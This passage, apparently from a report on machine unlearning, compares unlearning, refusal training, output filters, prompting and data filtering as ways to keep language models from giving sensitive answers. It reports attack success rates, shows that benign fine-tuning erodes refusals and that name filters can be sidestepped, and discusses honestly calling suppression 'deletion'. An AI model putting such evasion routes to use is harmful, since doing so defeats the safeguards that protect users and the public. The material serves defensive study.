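| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5% | 48.6% | 6.7% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.1% | 60.3% | 3.5% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 14.2% | 39.2% | 20.8% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.2% | 45.9% | 28.6% | 42.1% | 0.3% |

Ordinary unlearning did worse than refusal training in all four models. It had blocked all undisguised requests of the same kinds, so the models seem to have learned to recognise a style of question. The comparison measures willingness to comply more than knowledge, so unlearning might do better on a test of specialised facts. The medical column shows that refusal training has the same weakness as unlearning. The original models had already learned to refuse, but harmless medical training raised attack success in three of the four.

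Filters avoid that weakness because they sit outside the model, so fine-tuning the model leaves them in place. They can also be very simple. Thaker and colleagues tested one on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The filter only searched the model's answers for the names of the authors to be forgotten. It blocked the answers to 92% to 100% of the questions about those authors, depending on how many authors there were, and let through every answer about the others. Researchers still use filters as a baseline. *ICCU* (2026), for example, compares its method with two filters that inspect the user's question.

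Instructions in the prompt were less dependable. Telling a 7B Llama 2 model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter halved its familiarity score, and the instruction worked better on larger models. But it also cut the 7B model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 58% to 19%. Prompting had no effect on recall of TOFU's fictional authors.

The name filter would catch an honest user, but a determined one could ask for the answer in a form that leaves out the name. Better filters check meaning, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that input classifiers can greatly reduce successful attacks but doubt that they can stop every one. Unlearning therefore has a modest role as a second layer, because a request that gets past the filter still reaches a model that tends not to give the answer. If someone steals the model, they get it without the filter, and only the changes unlearning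 made to the weights still offer any protection.

Data filtering gives a private model a stronger second layer of protection. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model resisted many kinds of tampering, this would be strong evidence that it lacks a capability, and a better basis for a safety argument than a record of failed prompts. They also suggest that a provider could give such a model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it serves trusted users.

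### When suppression is reported as deletion

If a developer uses a good filter or a well-tested unlearning method and announces that it has deleted the data, the claim can be legally false from the start, even though people who see only the model's answers might never find evidence against it.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing training data from suppressing outputs, and argue that neither alone meets most legal and policy aims. By removal they mean retraining without particular examples, which is narrower than the sense used here. They count filters and most unlearning of generative models as suppression.

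Removing data from a model's training does not always keep the information out of its outputs, and blocking the outputs does not undo the training. If someone asks a company to delete their data because they never agreed to its use, they object to the training, and making the model decline to discuss them does not resolve that objection. But retraining without a person's phone number does not guarantee that the model will never produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues give a similar example from copyright. An image generator trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw a close likeness of him because it learned his appearance from people's openly licensed holiday photographs.

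Whether a person is entitled to removal or only suppression depends on the law. In a 2019 ruling on search engines, the European Union's highest court required Google to keep certain results from European users but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. Suppressing knowledge in a model is close to this. How Europe's right to erasure applies to a trained model is still disputed.

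Bogen and colleagues suspect that suppression is often what people want, and would have judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, without demanding perfect results. That standard depends on developers honestly describing what they did. For example, a filter that hides a person's details may have to store those details to recognise them, in which case a company would be wrong to call the filter deletion.

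The choice between "removed" and "suppressed" also affects what people do later. An engineer who reads that a model's virology knowledge was deleted has no reason to test for it after the next update, or to object when the company opens a fine-tuning service or publishes the weights. Since nobody can certify removal from the final weights, a developer would do better to report the method it used, the attacks it tried and the kind of access it assumed. "Suppressed for users of the service, not tested against fine-tuning" is a less impressive claim, but an engineer who reads it will know when to test again.
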